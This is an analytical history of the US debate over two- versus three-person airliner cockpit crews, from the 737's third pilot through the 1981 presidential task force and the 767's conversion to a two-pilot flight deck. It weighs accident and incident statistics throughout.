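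Weight was an even poorer guide to whether a cockpit needed a watcher. Of the five watching duties, only monitoring the engines and other systems is obviously related to an aircraft's size. Another aircraft on a collision course is no easier to see from a small airliner than from a large one, and in either a copilot can set the wrong altitude without the captain noticing. The best argument for using weight is that heavier aircraft usually carry more passengers, so a missed warning may kill more people. That would justify more care over large aircraft, but not necessarily another crew member.

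In 1964 the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Jet Transport Cockpit Study* concluded that crew size should depend on how complex an aircraft was to operate and on the resulting workload. In April 1965 the FAA, which by then wrote the safety rules, replaced the weight limit with the workload test in Appendix D. In the second part of his history, Komons (1981) writes that the rule was changed because it was a bad one and because automation and better cockpit design now made it possible to give most of the engineer's work to machines or to the pilots. Douglas had already asked the FAA to certify its DC-9 for two pilots, as had the British Aircraft Corporation for its One-Eleven.

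Douglas sent the FAA photographs of a full-size model of the DC-9 cockpit in May 1963. The company had put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot and all the indicators within view of both, and had simplified other systems. A panel of lights showed the crew which system had a fault. FAA test crews took about two and a half years to decide that two pilots could manage. Sensors took over part of the work of monitoring the aircraft's systems, and the two pilots did the rest while flying.

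Workload was a fairer test than weight because it was based on the crew's job. It also changed how a third crew member had to justify the seat, since the usual measurements left out monitoring. In 1948 the Board had accepted an engineer who sat in a jump seat and kept watch, but after 1965 having little to do by hand counted against a crew member.

### A third pilot on the 737

ALPA did little to oppose two-pilot crews on the DC-9 and the One-Eleven. But in November 1966 it adopted Article XX of its constitution, which required three pilots on any turbine-powered airliner certified from then on, except stretched versions of existing two-engined types.

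The immediate target was the Boeing 737, a short-haul jet with two engines, much like the DC-9. The FAA certified it for two pilots in December 1967, and some airlines had ordered it before the union changed its policy. Gordon, in *Memorandum Opinion*, a judge's ruling in a lawsuit between Piedmont Airlines and ALPA, records that Piedmont had decided to buy twelve in 1965. Unions often accept existing arrangements and resist new ones, because they can't easily take back what they have already conceded. But Article XX was harder to defend on safety grounds than the weight rule, since it required different crews for two similar aircraft because one had reached the FAA a couple of years later.

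Freeze writes in *Aviation's Safeguard*, a later article in ALPA's magazine, that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. This is inconsistent with the 737's certification for a crew of two. Boeing had designed a two-person cockpit, and airlines carried a third pilot because their agreements with ALPA or an arbitrator required it.

The third pilot on a 737 sat in the jump seat, where American had said its DC-6 engineers would have to sit. FAA inspectors had first claim on that seat and could turn up without notice, so an airline could not give the third pilot any duty that the other two depended on. One airline pilot who had flown both the DC-9 and the 737 called the third pilot's position "the most nonproductive job in the aircraft".

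He was probably right about the work, but productivity was the wrong measure for a job that consisted of looking out of the window and listening for mistakes. A better measure was how much the third pilot noticed that the other two would have missed.

### What the third pilot noticed

United and ALPA completed their *Crew Complement Evaluation Study* in March 1969, using observations by pilots flying 737s. It reported that the third crew member spotted significantly more aircraft than either the captain or the copilot did, and also caught significantly more missed procedures.

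When McLucas and colleagues reviewed the study in 1981, they found it neither surprising nor significant that the third pilot had seen other aircraft sooner and more often, because everyone in the cockpit had an interest in the outcome. The pilots' union wanted three seats, and the study might decide whether there would be three, so the third pilot had a reason to look hard and the other two had a reason not to compete with him. This could affect the result without anyone cheating, since a pilot who knows that a colleague is watching for traffic, and that sightings are being counted, may leave more of the looking to him.

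The objection weakens the study but doesn't show that its result was wrong. A third person with nothing else to do ought to see more than two pilots do while flying, which was ALPA's argument for having a third crew member. United also had an interest, opposed to ALPA's, because it would be paying the third crew members' salaries.

A bigger problem is that the study compared the third pilot with each of the others separately, when it needed to measure how much he added to the two of them together. Suppose that 100 aircraft pass within sight, and that the third pilot sees 60 of them while the captain and copilot see 45 each. If the captain and copilot always see different aircraft, they cover 90, and the third pilot can add at most ten. If they always see the same ones, they miss 55, and he could see all 55. In both cases he sees 15 more than either of them, so the study's comparison would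 not show how much he added.

A better test would have put two-person and three-person crews on the same routes, with observers who worked for neither the airline nor the union. Missed altitudes and late sightings of other aircraft happen much more often than accidents, so a few months of flying might have revealed any large difference. The crews would still have known they were being watched and would probably have been on their best behaviour, but that would have applied to both groups.

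### Arbitration, bargaining and a strike

In 1970 federal arbitrators required United to fly its 737s with three pilots for the length of the next union contract. They thought that two should eventually be enough but that a third would contribute to safety while the aircraft was new. The decision applied only to United, though it influenced Western, Wien and Frontier to accept three as well.

Aloha Airlines, which flew between the Hawaiian islands, won the right to use two-person crews in arbitration in 1971. Its arbitrator cited light traffic and good weather, but he did not think the same reasoning applied elsewhere and endorsed three-person crews for other 737 operations in the United States. Wien, an Alaskan airline, sought two-person crews through arbitration in 1973. Its arbitrator compared the two earlier cases, decided that Wien's conditions were more like United's than Aloha's, and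 ruled for three-person crews.

These decisions at least treated the need for a third watcher as dependent on where an aircraft flew, a sensible consideration missing from both the weight rule and Article XX. The arbitrators also favoured the union more than the eventual outcome suggests. Two of the three rulings kept the third pilot, and the other recommended keeping him everywhere except Hawaii.

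Airlines then got rid of him by other means.

| Airline | How it settled the crew of its 737s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United | Arbitration, 1970 | Three until 1981 |
| Aloha | Arbitration, 1971 | Two |
| Piedmont | Agreement with its pilots | Two, in exchange for higher pay and shorter hours |
| Frontier | New contract, 1976 | Two, after similar bargaining |
| Wien | Arbitration, 1973, then a strike from 1977 to 1979 | Three, then two |
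| Western | Followed the United decision | Still three in mid-1981 |

The cost of a third pilot explains the effort to eliminate the position. Komons cites an estimate from around 1981 that a third pilot cost an airline up to $200,000 a year for each aircraft. The figure was high because each jet needed four crews to keep it in use, and airlines also paid for training and time spent away from home. For a fleet of 50 aircraft, that comes to as much as $10 million a year.

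Piedmont and Frontier shared some of the saving with their pilots. The pilots may have believed their own safety argument even though they gave up the third crew member in return. People in many jobs accept some risk in exchange for money, and shorter hours could make the remaining two pilots more alert, which would answer part of the complaint about fatigue that ALPA had been making since 1947. But passengers would have borne much of any added risk, and they took no part in the negotiations.

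When Wien decided in 1977 to cut its 737 crews to two, its pilots refused to trade away the third crew position and went on strike for 21 months. President Carter appointed an emergency board, which brought the two sides to an agreement in 1979, and the pilots accepted two-person crews. Wien was flying the same aircraft as in 1973, when an arbitrator had found that its conditions required a crew of three. Airlines had gained six more years of experience with the 737, which was a fair reason to reconsider the question, but it is less clear that a strike was a good way to do so.

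ALPA's members disagreed about whether a third pilot was needed. In 1974, when Douglas was preparing a longer DC-9, the union's executive board ruled that the aircraft was too different from the original to count as a stretched version and that it needed three pilots. DC-9 pilots, who had flown with two for years and saw no problem with it, led a successful move to overturn the decision. McLucas and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they talked to pilots. Those used to crews of three tended to doubt that two was as safe, while those used to two tended not to. Pilots became confident in the crew size they knew, but they could not learn from that experience alone how it compared with the other.

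By 1979 only United and Western still flew 737s with three-person crews. United received its first 737 in February 1968 and kept the third pilot until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, so the introductory period set by the arbitrators lasted 13 years.

### Why two crew sizes on one aircraft settled so little

Comparisons between airliners with two-person and three-person crews usually involve different aircraft. A 727 and a DC-9 differ in their engines, cockpits and routes, so a difference in safety between them may not come from crew size. The 737 seemed to avoid this problem, because US airlines flew it with two pilots and with three for more than a decade. This looks like the natural experiment that both sides needed.

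McLucas and colleagues made the comparison and found no statistically significant difference in accident rates. They also looked at violations of air regulations on which the FAA acted between 1975 and 1979. There were five on 737s with two pilots and three on 737s with three, which they considered too few to compare.

Even a very useful third pilot would have been hard to detect in the accident record. Take two groups with the same number of flights, one with a accidents and the other with b. As a rule of thumb, the difference is larger than chance would normally produce if

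(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 2

If a third pilot prevented half of all crew-related accidents, 24 accidents in the two-person group and 12 in the three-person group would just reach the threshold. At the 1970s rate for US two-person jets, 1.46 per million departures, the two-person group would need roughly 16 million departures to have 24 accidents, and the three-person group would need another 16 million. All the two-person jets in the United States had made little more than 19 million departures by 1981, and three-person 737s made only about a tenth of departures by two-engined jets between 1978 and 1980. There were far too few flights to show even a halving of the accident rate, and showing a smaller benefit would have taken many more.

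The other difficulty, which more flights would not have fixed, was that comparing crew sizes also meant comparing airlines. United and Aloha differed in training, maintenance, airports and weather. The arbitrators had made this worse by choosing crew sizes according to flying conditions. Aloha could use two pilots because its flying looked easy, and Wien at first had to use three because its flying looked hard. If the airlines with three pilots had the same accident rate as the airlines with two, the third pilot might have been useless, or he might have been making up for worse weather and busier skies. Hospitals have a similar problem when they compare treatments, because doctors give the strongest ones to the sickest patients.

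Even a clear result would not have shown whether flight engineers in general made a difference, because the third pilot on a 737 had no panel and no fixed duties. An engineer on a 727 ran the fuel and electrical systems from his own station.

Even the existing records were hard to use because they often left out how many people had been in the cockpit. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential scheme that pilots and controllers use to report errors and near misses, had no code for crew size. McLucas and colleagues' analysts had to infer it from clues in the pilots' accounts, such as the route or a mention of what a third person was doing. They could work out the crew size in 86 of 149 reports of two-engined aircraft straying from their assigned altitude.

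## The 1981 presidential task force on two-pilot airliners

By 1980 the argument had moved from the 737 to a new generation of jets. In August the FAA certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots. Boeing was designing two-person cockpits for the 757 and 767, and Airbus one for the A310. ALPA sued over the DC-9-80 and threatened to stop airline flights nationwide. President Reagan then gave three men 120 days to decide whether two people could fly the new jets safely.

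The task force decided that two pilots were enough. Its evidence showed that two-pilot jets had a safe record by the standards of the day, but was too limited to show that a third crew member made no difference.

### The threatened walkout

ALPA's leaders were under pressure from both sides. According to *Flying the Line Vol 2*, the union's own history, United's pilots walked out of its 1980 convention over the size of cockpit crews and threatened to leave ALPA. Delta's pilots, who were content to fly the DC-9 with two pilots, talked of leaving too.

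ALPA called a nationwide stoppage for about 1 March 1981, complaining that the government was ignoring its safety proposals. It dropped the plan in February after winning a promise that a presidential commission would settle one of the issues instead of the FAA, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (6)*. Reagan appointed the task force on 5 March. He said he had bypassed the FAA because it had no Administrator or deputy, although ALPA had already been promised a commission. Both posts were in fact vacant, and an FAA history records that the last Administrator, Langhorne Bond, had left on the day of Reagan's inauguration.

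Tom Ashwood, ALPA's secretary, later called the inquiry a "set-up" between the union's president, J. J. O'Donnell, and Reagan's transportation secretary, Drew Lewis, and said people knew the result beforehand. Ashwood wanted three-pilot crews and had argued with O'Donnell over how to get them, and the union's history cites no documents to support his claim. It is easier to believe a milder version, that a presidential panel's ruling against ALPA would let O'Donnell stop fighting for a policy that was splitting the union without having to abandon it himself. His executive administrator, Jack Bavis, recalled that O'Donnell upheld the policy without believing that the DC-9 needed a third pilot.

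None of the three members worked for an airline, an airliner manufacturer or a union. John McLucas, the chairman, ran part of a satellite company. He had led the FAA from November 1975 to April 1977, so he was judging an agency he used to run, but Douglas did not apply to certify the DC-9-80 until August 1977, after he had left. Fred Drinkwater ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre and had commanded large jet transports for 15 years. Howard Leaf, an Air Force general, was a former test pilot.

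The task force held ten days of hearings in May, and 16 organisations and individuals testified. Only the members, their staff and a speaker's own representative could question a speaker. ALPA and Boeing therefore could not cross-examine each other's witnesses, though ALPA could rebut Boeing in a later session. NASA and the Air Force lent specialists to study accidents, air traffic, cockpit technology, human performance and certification. The members also rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

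### The case for three and the case for two

Most supporters of a third crew member argued that a third person added a margin of safety when the cockpit suddenly got busy, not that two-pilot jets were unsafe. ALPA even conceded that airliners might one day no longer need a third crew member. Opponents said that a crew of two was at least as safe as a crew of three, and some thought it was safer.

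| Issue | ALPA and the flight engineers' union | Manufacturers and airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Two pilots often have as much as they can handle, and the tests ignore mental effort | Automation has cut the work, and a third person with little to do gets bored and distracts the others |
| Traffic | The skies are "hostile", and a third pair of eyes prevents collisions | Collisions are rare, and the view from the third seat is poor |
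| Distraction | A third person can deal with the cabin and with company radio calls | Airlines should keep those interruptions out of the cockpit |
| Incapacitation | A third person can restrain a sick colleague and help with the landing | It is rare, and in a two-pilot cockpit the remaining pilot can reach everything |
| Reliability | New systems fail more often than promised, which adds work | New systems are more reliable and have backups |

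The Allied Pilots Association, which represented American Airlines pilots, took a position between the two. It said the question was whether two people in a cockpit built for two could do as well as a larger crew in a cockpit built for them. This framing was better because nobody was proposing to fly a 727 with its engineer's panel unattended.

McLucas and colleagues thought the unions were exaggerating about traffic. The FAA expected take-offs and landings at airports where it ran the control tower to rise by 43 per cent between 1980 and 1992, and Boeing thought that forecast was too high. ALPA complained that air traffic control computers were unreliable, but according to FAA records, the time between failures for four radar and computer systems almost doubled from 1977 to 1980.

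The unions' position was also inconsistent. They did not object to two pilots on smaller airliners, such as the Dash 7, that would fly through the same traffic, and they wanted to keep the engineer's sideways-facing panel, which turned the third crew member's eyes away from the front windows.

ALPA's evidence on reliability had a different fault. ALPA used reports of equipment trouble from 1974 to 1978 to argue that newer technology failed more often, but the newer aircraft were also the biggest, and airlines were not yet used to them. In 1976, for example, the CF-6 engine on the newer wide-bodied jets shut down in flight twice as often as the older JT8, but the CF-6 was in its third full year of service, while the JT8 had been flying for 13 years. When the task force compared the two engines at the same age, the CF-6 had the lower shutdown rate in seven of its first eight years.

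Some of the manufacturers' figures were predictions. Boeing expected the electronic flight instruments on the 757 and 767 to run for 1,500 hours between failures, compared with 1,200 for the older instruments on the 747. The task force could not confirm this, but it found no sign that the new equipment would be worse.

### Incapacitation

The task force found 59 cases of crew incapacitation on US airlines between 1971 and 1980, 49 of them on aircraft with three-person crews. The rate per flight hour was 1.3 times as high with three people as with two, which is about what we would expect, since three people should fall ill 1.5 times as often as two. The comparison doesn't help decide how many people an airliner needs, because ALPA was worried about what happened after a pilot collapsed.

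The record on pilot incapacitation favoured the airlines. No scheduled US airline had suffered a fatal accident from a known incapacitation, whatever its crew size. Two cases in the union's history suggest that the first officer's ability to take over mattered. In 1979 the captain of a Braniff 747 died at the controls between Honolulu and Dallas, and the first officer, a former 727 captain, landed safely. In 1966 the captain of a Lockheed Electra had a fatal heart attack on a military charter flight, which falls outside the record for scheduled airlines. The first officer could not cope, and the crash killed more than 70 people.

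Both types carried a flight engineer, but in each case the outcome depended on the remaining pilot. That fits the task force's conclusion that training and procedures mattered more than crew size. The task force added that not all airlines provided the training, and it asked the FAA to require it.

### The decision

On 2 July 1981 the members unanimously reported that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that the FAA had certified it properly. They said a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety." They reached a similar conclusion about the 757, 767 and A310, but said only that two people could "potentially" fly them safely, because the flight tests were still to come. They saw no reason for a large aircraft to need more than two crew members, as long as airlines provided relief crews on very long flights. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*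 called the decision a blow to ALPA.

The task force also made 18 recommendations, five of them about how the FAA should decide crew size. Its findings and recommendations together show who or what it expected to take over the third crew member's monitoring duties.

| Watching duty | What the task force relied on |
|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | Automatic monitoring, backup systems and better displays for the two pilots |
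| Flight path | The two pilots, automatic flight guidance and better landing aids at airports |
| Outside traffic | Air traffic control, the two pilots and new collision warning equipment |
| The other crew members | Training in spotting incapacitation and in crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to share tasks and speak up |

Some of this did not exist yet. The FAA had chosen its collision warning system, TCAS, only nine days before the report, and it expected production to take another three or four years. McLucas and his colleagues urged the FAA to hurry, but they did not make the two-person crew wait for the equipment, because they thought two pilots were already safe without it. If ALPA was right about the third pair of eyes, though, passengers would fly for several years with neither a third crew member nor the warning system.

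### Accident rates and their uncertainty

The task force itself analyzed 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It classed 74 as crew-related because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

McLucas and colleagues published the rates but not the number of accidents for each size of crew. Simple algebra recovers them. Let D₂ and D₃ be the millions of departures with two-person and three-person crews. The rates for all accidents and for crew-related accidents then give

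2.86 D₂ + 6.28 D₃ = 230

1.46 D₂ + 1.73 D₃ = 74

so D₂ is about 15.8 and D₃ about 29.4. Multiplying these by the crew-related rates gives about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. The hourly rates lead to the same split.

Those counts make it possible to estimate how far chance could have moved each comparison. For crew-related accidents, the 95 per cent range runs from the observed ratio divided by 1.64 to the ratio multiplied by 1.64, because

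e^(1.96 × √(1/23 + 1/51)) ≈ 1.64

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews | Ratio of two to three | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 | 0.46 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 | 0.89 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.65 | 1.0 to 2.7 |

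The rates are the task force's. The ratios and ranges are a reconstruction from rounded figures, so their edges are approximate.

The task force called only the difference in the first row statistically significant. Most of that difference came from turbulence injuries on the 747, which have little to do with how many people are in the cockpit.

The two-pilot jets' rate of crew-related accidents per departure could have been anywhere from half the three-person jets' rate to 40 per cent above it. Per hour, their rate could have been anywhere from the same to nearly three times as high. The per-hour difference is of borderline statistical significance, and rounding in the published rates is enough to determine whether it counts as significant. The task force also made many comparisons, so a borderline result could have occurred by chance.

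The task force sensibly preferred to count accidents per departure, since crew-related accidents happened mostly at take-off and landing, and an hourly rate makes aircraft that fly long routes look safer. But this preference does not narrow the range.

### Which accidents to count

The FAA, Boeing and ALPA had each studied the accident record and reached a conclusion that supported its own position. Their results depended heavily on which accidents and aircraft they included.

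The FAA published its study in 1978 and extended it in 1981 to cover 1967 to 1979. The study compared five types of jet and excluded accidents that the crew could not have influenced. Two-pilot aircraft had a significantly lower accident rate per departure than aircraft with three-person crews, but the FAA concluded only that airlines were flying them as safely.

When the task force checked the work, it found that the FAA had not applied its own rules consistently. Applying them properly removed another 50 accidents. The FAA had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-pilot crews, but the corrected rate was slightly higher than the three-person rate, and the difference was no longer significant. The original result had therefore depended on mistakes in sorting the accidents. The task force still agreed with the FAA's modest conclusion.

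Boeing went further and claimed that two-pilot jets had the better record. Its study of airlines worldwide found that between 1968 and 1980 these jets had a significantly better record for accidents overall, fatal accidents, accidents that destroyed the aircraft and accidents caused by the crew. R. K. Hinz of Western Airlines replied that Boeing had not followed the NTSB's findings when deciding which accidents the crew had caused, and that by his count three-person crews did better.

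McLucas and his colleagues had no serious complaint about Boeing's data, but they objected to what Boeing inferred from it. In many of the accidents, a third person would have had no time to act, or the captain already had all the information he needed. Those accidents are not evidence of how crew size affects safety, whichever type of aircraft was involved.

ALPA objected that Boeing's three-person group included wide-bodied jets, which had more accidents for reasons other than crew size. The objection was fair, but ALPA then made its own unfair comparison by adding several propeller-driven airliners to the two-person group. These had a significantly higher rate of crew-related accidents than the two-pilot jets. A separate ALPA committee, led by the United pilot John LeRoy, had gone through the FAA's accident and incident reports and concluded that three-person crews were safer.

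The NTSB's files on the 74 crew-related accidents did not help, because investigators had not considered crew size and had described what happened in detail but not why. The FAA knew about this gap. That March, its head of aviation standards, Walter Luffsey, told the audience at the FAA's *Third Human Factors Workshop on Aviation* (1981) that their mission was to investigate the "Why" of human error.

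This gap makes the accident record weaker evidence than the rates suggest. When an investigator records only that the pilots descended too low, readers can't tell whether a third person might have stopped the accident or would have been just as confused. Adding up such cases doesn't resolve this. The task force therefore had only the rates, which were too uncertain to settle the matter.

### Altitude errors and near misses

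The task force also looked at errors, which are much more common than accidents, and several of these signals favoured the third crew member.

ALPA had found that two-person crews told ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting scheme, about significantly more departures from their assigned altitude. The task force checked this with 282 reports from May 1978 to June 1980. Where it could not tell the crew size of a twin-engined jet, it divided the cases in proportion to the number of flights made by each crew size. It got the same result as ALPA. Two-person crews also reported more trouble with distractions.

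McLucas and colleagues set these findings aside because the reports were voluntary and unverified, and because the difference did not appear in accidents or in the 176 crew-related rule violations for which the FAA's records identified the aircraft.

The first reason is good, because pilots who wanted a third crew member had a motive to report what went wrong without one. The second is weaker, because the accident figures were too uncertain to show any but a large difference, and FAA violations include only the errors that the agency discovered and acted on. A real difference in altitude errors could easily not have shown up in either.

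Near misses are harder to interpret. From 1975 to 1980, three-person crews reported 25.17 near collisions per million departures and two-person crews reported 15.09. Per hour, the rates were almost equal. Boeing found similar rates per departure. The higher rate per departure for three-person crews is not clear evidence against having a third crew member, because a near miss is recorded only if someone sees the other aircraft. A crew that keeps a better lookout may report more near misses while being in less danger.

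The task force also looked at ASRS reports in which a three-person crew had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The third crew member saw it first in 37 per cent of them. This is impressive for the person with the worst view, since the figure would have been 33 per cent if all three had been equally good at spotting traffic. But these were selected cases, which leave out aircraft that nobody saw or that the crew saw too late. They also cannot show whether the pilots would have seen the aircraft themselves a few seconds later. The United–ALPA study of the 737 had the same weakness.

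Actual collisions were too rare to show which crew size was safer. The task force found 12 involving US airline jets between 1967 and 1979. It excluded those that the crew could not have avoided, and a DC-9 collision in which a third qualified captain had been sitting in the jump seat. That left three collisions with two-person crews and five with three-person crews, or 0.22 and 0.21 per million departures, rates so close that one more or one fewer collision could have reversed their order.

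The evidence against the third crew member also had a selection problem. The NTSB had studied 17 accidents during approach and landing, 12 of them on aircraft with three-person crews. The third crew member warned the pilot that the aircraft was off its path in only two of those 12. The task force treated this as a reason to doubt that third crew members were useful monitors, but the study covered only accidents, so it left out any flights on which a warning had prevented one.

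But these were all accidents, so they exclude the flights on which a warning prevented one. Suppose three-person crews begin 1,000 dangerous approaches. The third crew member speaks up in 990, and the pilot corrects 988 of those. The other two warnings fail, and the ten approaches without a warning also end in accidents. Investigators would have 12 accidents to study, only two of them with a warning, even though the third crew member spoke up 99 per cent of the time.

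The real figure was surely lower than that, but the NTSB's study is not enough to determine it. The study does show that a third crew member did not always prevent a crash, because ten of the crews that crashed had one who gave no warning. The unions had many examples of a third crew member preventing trouble, but the task force also found reports in which one had apparently helped to cause it.

### How Douglas and the FAA tested the DC-9-80

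The FAA's handbook for test crews reserved Chapter 187 for minimum flight crew, but nobody had written the chapter. The people judging the DC-9-80 relied on past practice and the list of workload factors in Appendix D.

The test programme took more than 1,000 flying hours, and the FAA took part in 40 per cent of them. For the crew-size evaluation, Douglas and FAA pilots flew the usual mock airline schedule, with simulated breakdowns. Each crew flew three days in a row, by day and by night, with longer duty hours and more landings than most airlines scheduled. Afterwards, all the evaluators agreed that two people could operate the aircraft safely.

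ALPA also found in the pilots' daily logs that the crews had made numerous errors, even though their workload had never become high. It wondered how many they would have made on a bad day. The question mattered because a third person was supposed to catch errors as well as share the work, and a crew that is comfortable with its workload can still miss a wrong altitude setting.

Time-line analysis, the main numerical measure, was even less relevant, because it left out mental work altogether. ALPA also complained that Douglas had averaged the results, which can hide the busiest moments. A crew that is busy 30 per cent of the time for nine minutes and all of the time in the tenth has an average workload of only 37 per cent.

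ALPA's alternative was no better. ALPA counted the duties in the operating manuals for the DC-9-80 and three aircraft with three-person crews, and found more work per person on the DC-9-80. But many of those duties came before take-off or after landing, when there was no hurry. The count also weighted easy and difficult tasks equally.

*Objective Methods for Developing Indices of Pilot Workload* (Chiles, 1977) had already reviewed the possible measures for the FAA a month before Douglas applied to certify the aircraft. The manufacturers told the task force that there was still no generally accepted measure of mental workload, and McLucas and colleagues agreed. They said Douglas could have added other techniques to its tests, but gave no evidence for their view that these would probably not have changed the decision. Better methods soon followed. In 1984 the airline Britannia began comparing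 the 767 with the 737 on ordinary passenger flights, using a ten-point rating scale and the pilot's heart rate (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992).

The task force thought that the opinions of experienced pilots might be the best measure available. Pilots who have flown an aircraft through a storm know whether they felt overloaded, but they cannot easily report what they failed to notice.

No one ever measured what a third crew member would have added. The FAA judged the DC-9-80 against the DC-9-50, an older two-pilot aircraft that it had approved after a six-day evaluation. Boeing planned to judge the 757 and 767 against the older 737.

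To get that measurement, ALPA and the flight engineers asked for full-mission simulation, in which a crew flies a complete trip in a simulator with realistic traffic, weather and breakdowns. They also wanted each new aircraft tested with both two-person and three-person crews. The FAA said it lacked suitable simulators. The manufacturers said that a simulator can copy a new aircraft only after flight tests have shown how it behaves, so the requirement would cause long and costly delays.

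The task force accepted much of this but encouraged more use of simulators. Airbus already planned to have a simulator ready for the last three months of the A310's certification, with an observer recording the crew's errors. The task force sided with the manufacturers, however, on the test comparing two-person and three-person crews. It thought training, experience, personality and cockpit design affected performance so much that no practical experiment could isolate the effect of crew size.

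The task force may have been too pessimistic about measuring the effect of crew size in a controlled experiment. Researchers deal with differences between people by testing many crews and assigning them at random to each arrangement. Such an experiment would have been expensive, and it would have needed a cockpit with work for a third person. But if the task force was right, both sides faced the same difficulty, because accident records covering different aircraft, routes and airlines were unlikely to reveal the effect either.

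### Flying with the automation out of order

The argument for two pilots assumed that the automation was working. But airliners may legally take off with some equipment broken, if it is on an FAA-approved document called the minimum equipment list. The list exists because airliners have backups for many systems, and canceling a flight for every minor fault would be wasteful.

Many pilots told the task force that the FAA had not thought hard enough about combinations of faults. Some said airlines flew aircraft several times in a row with too many broken items. They were especially worried about automatic equipment, because the FAA had counted it as a reason a third crew member was unnecessary. If that equipment fails, the two pilots have to do its work themselves.

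Combinations of faults are hard to test because there are so many. A list of 50 items has 1,225 possible pairs. Most would make little difference to the pilots, but somebody has to find the ones that would.

The FAA drew up the list under its operating rules, separately from deciding the size of the crew. The manufacturers, the airlines and the FAA generally agreed that the crew-size tests should consider combinations of faults more thoroughly. The task force recommended preparing the list and testing such combinations while the FAA was still deciding how many crew members the aircraft needed.

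The task force nevertheless concluded that the FAA had dealt with the issue adequately on the DC-9-80, citing the tests with broken equipment and the FAA's 16 years of experience with the list for the DC-9. The tests are relevant evidence. The experience is less relevant because almost all of it came from earlier models, which did not have the digital flight guidance system, the biggest change in the pilots' work. A better argument than the experience is that this system had two computers, either of which could run all of it, so losing it completely was unlikely.

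### From "indistinguishable" to "at least as safe"

McLucas and colleagues reviewed the safety records of aircraft with two-person and three-person crews and called the records "statistically indistinguishable". They judged two-person crews to be "at least as safe" as three-person crews.

Indistinguishable safety records do not show that one aircraft is at least as safe as another, because there may be too little data to reveal a difference. Regulators call "at least as safe" an equivalent level of safety, and showing it requires evidence that rules out any increase in risk large enough to matter. The task force's figures could not rule out a 40 per cent increase in crew-related accidents per departure.

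Suppose that the two crew sizes really were equally safe and that the FAA wanted to exclude an increase of more than 10 per cent. If a and b are the numbers of crew-related accidents in the two groups, it would need

1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b) ≤ ln 1.1

With departures divided as they were in the 1970s, that would take about 1,900 crew-related accidents. There had been 74 in ten years, so at that rate a regulator would have to wait about 250 years.

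The possible harm was also small in absolute terms. An accident rate 40 per cent above the three-person figure would mean about 0.7 extra crew-related accidents per million departures. Two-pilot jets made 42 per cent of scheduled US passenger departures in 1980, or a little under two million flights, so the worst end of the range is roughly one extra accident a year. Most accidents killed nobody, and US airlines had no fatal accidents in more than four million scheduled passenger flights in 1980. It was reasonable to call this safe, but also reasonable for ALPA to want to avoid one accident a year.

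The outcome therefore depended on the burden of proof. The manufacturer had to show only that its proposed crew was sufficient, not that it was as safe as a larger one. If it did, the FAA believed it had to approve the aircraft. ALPA argued that a third crew member would add a margin of safety, so it had to prove that the margin existed, but the task force had rejected its proposed test as impractical.

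There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on those who wanted a third crew member. Two-pilot jets had made more than 19 million departures by 1981, so the two-person crew was no longer an experiment. A regulator cannot require every precaution that might help just because nobody has proved it useless. The task force also thought that collision warnings, better landing aids and other measures would improve safety more than a third crew member would.

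But the burden of proof had shifted, though no one had shown that the third person's watching was unnecessary. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board had refused to let American Airlines fly the DC-6 with two people while scientists studied the question. By 1981 a two-person crew was the default, and anyone who wanted three had to supply the evidence, much of which investigators and manufacturers had never collected.

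Critics asked for the FAA to review its crew-size decisions periodically, since traffic and working conditions change during the decades an aircraft type is in service. The task force thought this unnecessary because the FAA already inspected airlines and its pilots regularly rode along to observe crews, which should reveal any decline in safety. An inspector in the jump seat can see whether two pilots are coping, but he cannot observe them without adding a third person to the cockpit. The task force asked for better accident databases and strong support for ASRS, but in its 18 numbered recommendations it did not ask investigators to consider whether another crew member might have prevented an accident.

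## What replaced the flight engineer on large airliners

Computers took over most of the flight engineer's monitoring, and the pilots had to work out what the warnings meant. When the presidential task force accepted two-pilot airliners in July 1981, Boeing was already assembling the first 767s with a seat and panel for a flight engineer. By 1989, even a new version of the 747 flew with two pilots.

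### Changing the 767 from three seats to two

In the 1970s Boeing believed that the 757 and 767 would need at least the option of a two-person cockpit, because it would reduce weight and airlines' operating costs. By the end of 1978 it was planning three cockpit layouts for the 767, according to *767-300 Flight Deck*, a caption in Boeing's picture library. Boeing designed a three-person version in case unions or regulators insisted on one, FlightGlobal reports.

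According to *Boeing 757/767 Commonality Design Philosophy* (1981), 75 per cent of replaceable equipment units suited both versions. Boeing had also made the 757 and 767 so alike that a pilot qualified on one could fly the other, but only if both had the same size of crew. An airline that wanted to move pilots freely between the 757 and 767 therefore had a reason to choose one crew size for both.

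Eastern, the 757's launch customer, at first agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member. The third pilot on a 737 had nothing to operate, but George Jehn, formerly of Eastern, told Key.Aero that the policy at the time required a third person with full duties and a panel on every new jet.

After the task force reported, nearly all the 767's customers switched to a two-person cockpit. Boeing had to rework about 30 aircraft, according to *The 767* (Hamilton, 2026). Its workers removed the engineer's station and fitted different displays and electronics. A contributor to *UAL Thinking???*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, recalls that the first 767 still had a three-person cockpit when it flew, and that airlines expected to recover the cost of conversion in less than two years. If a 767's engineer cost about as much as the third pilot on a 737, which Komons put at up to $200,000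 a year for each aircraft, the conversion cost less than $400,000 per aircraft. The airlines then kept the saving for as long as they flew the aircraft.

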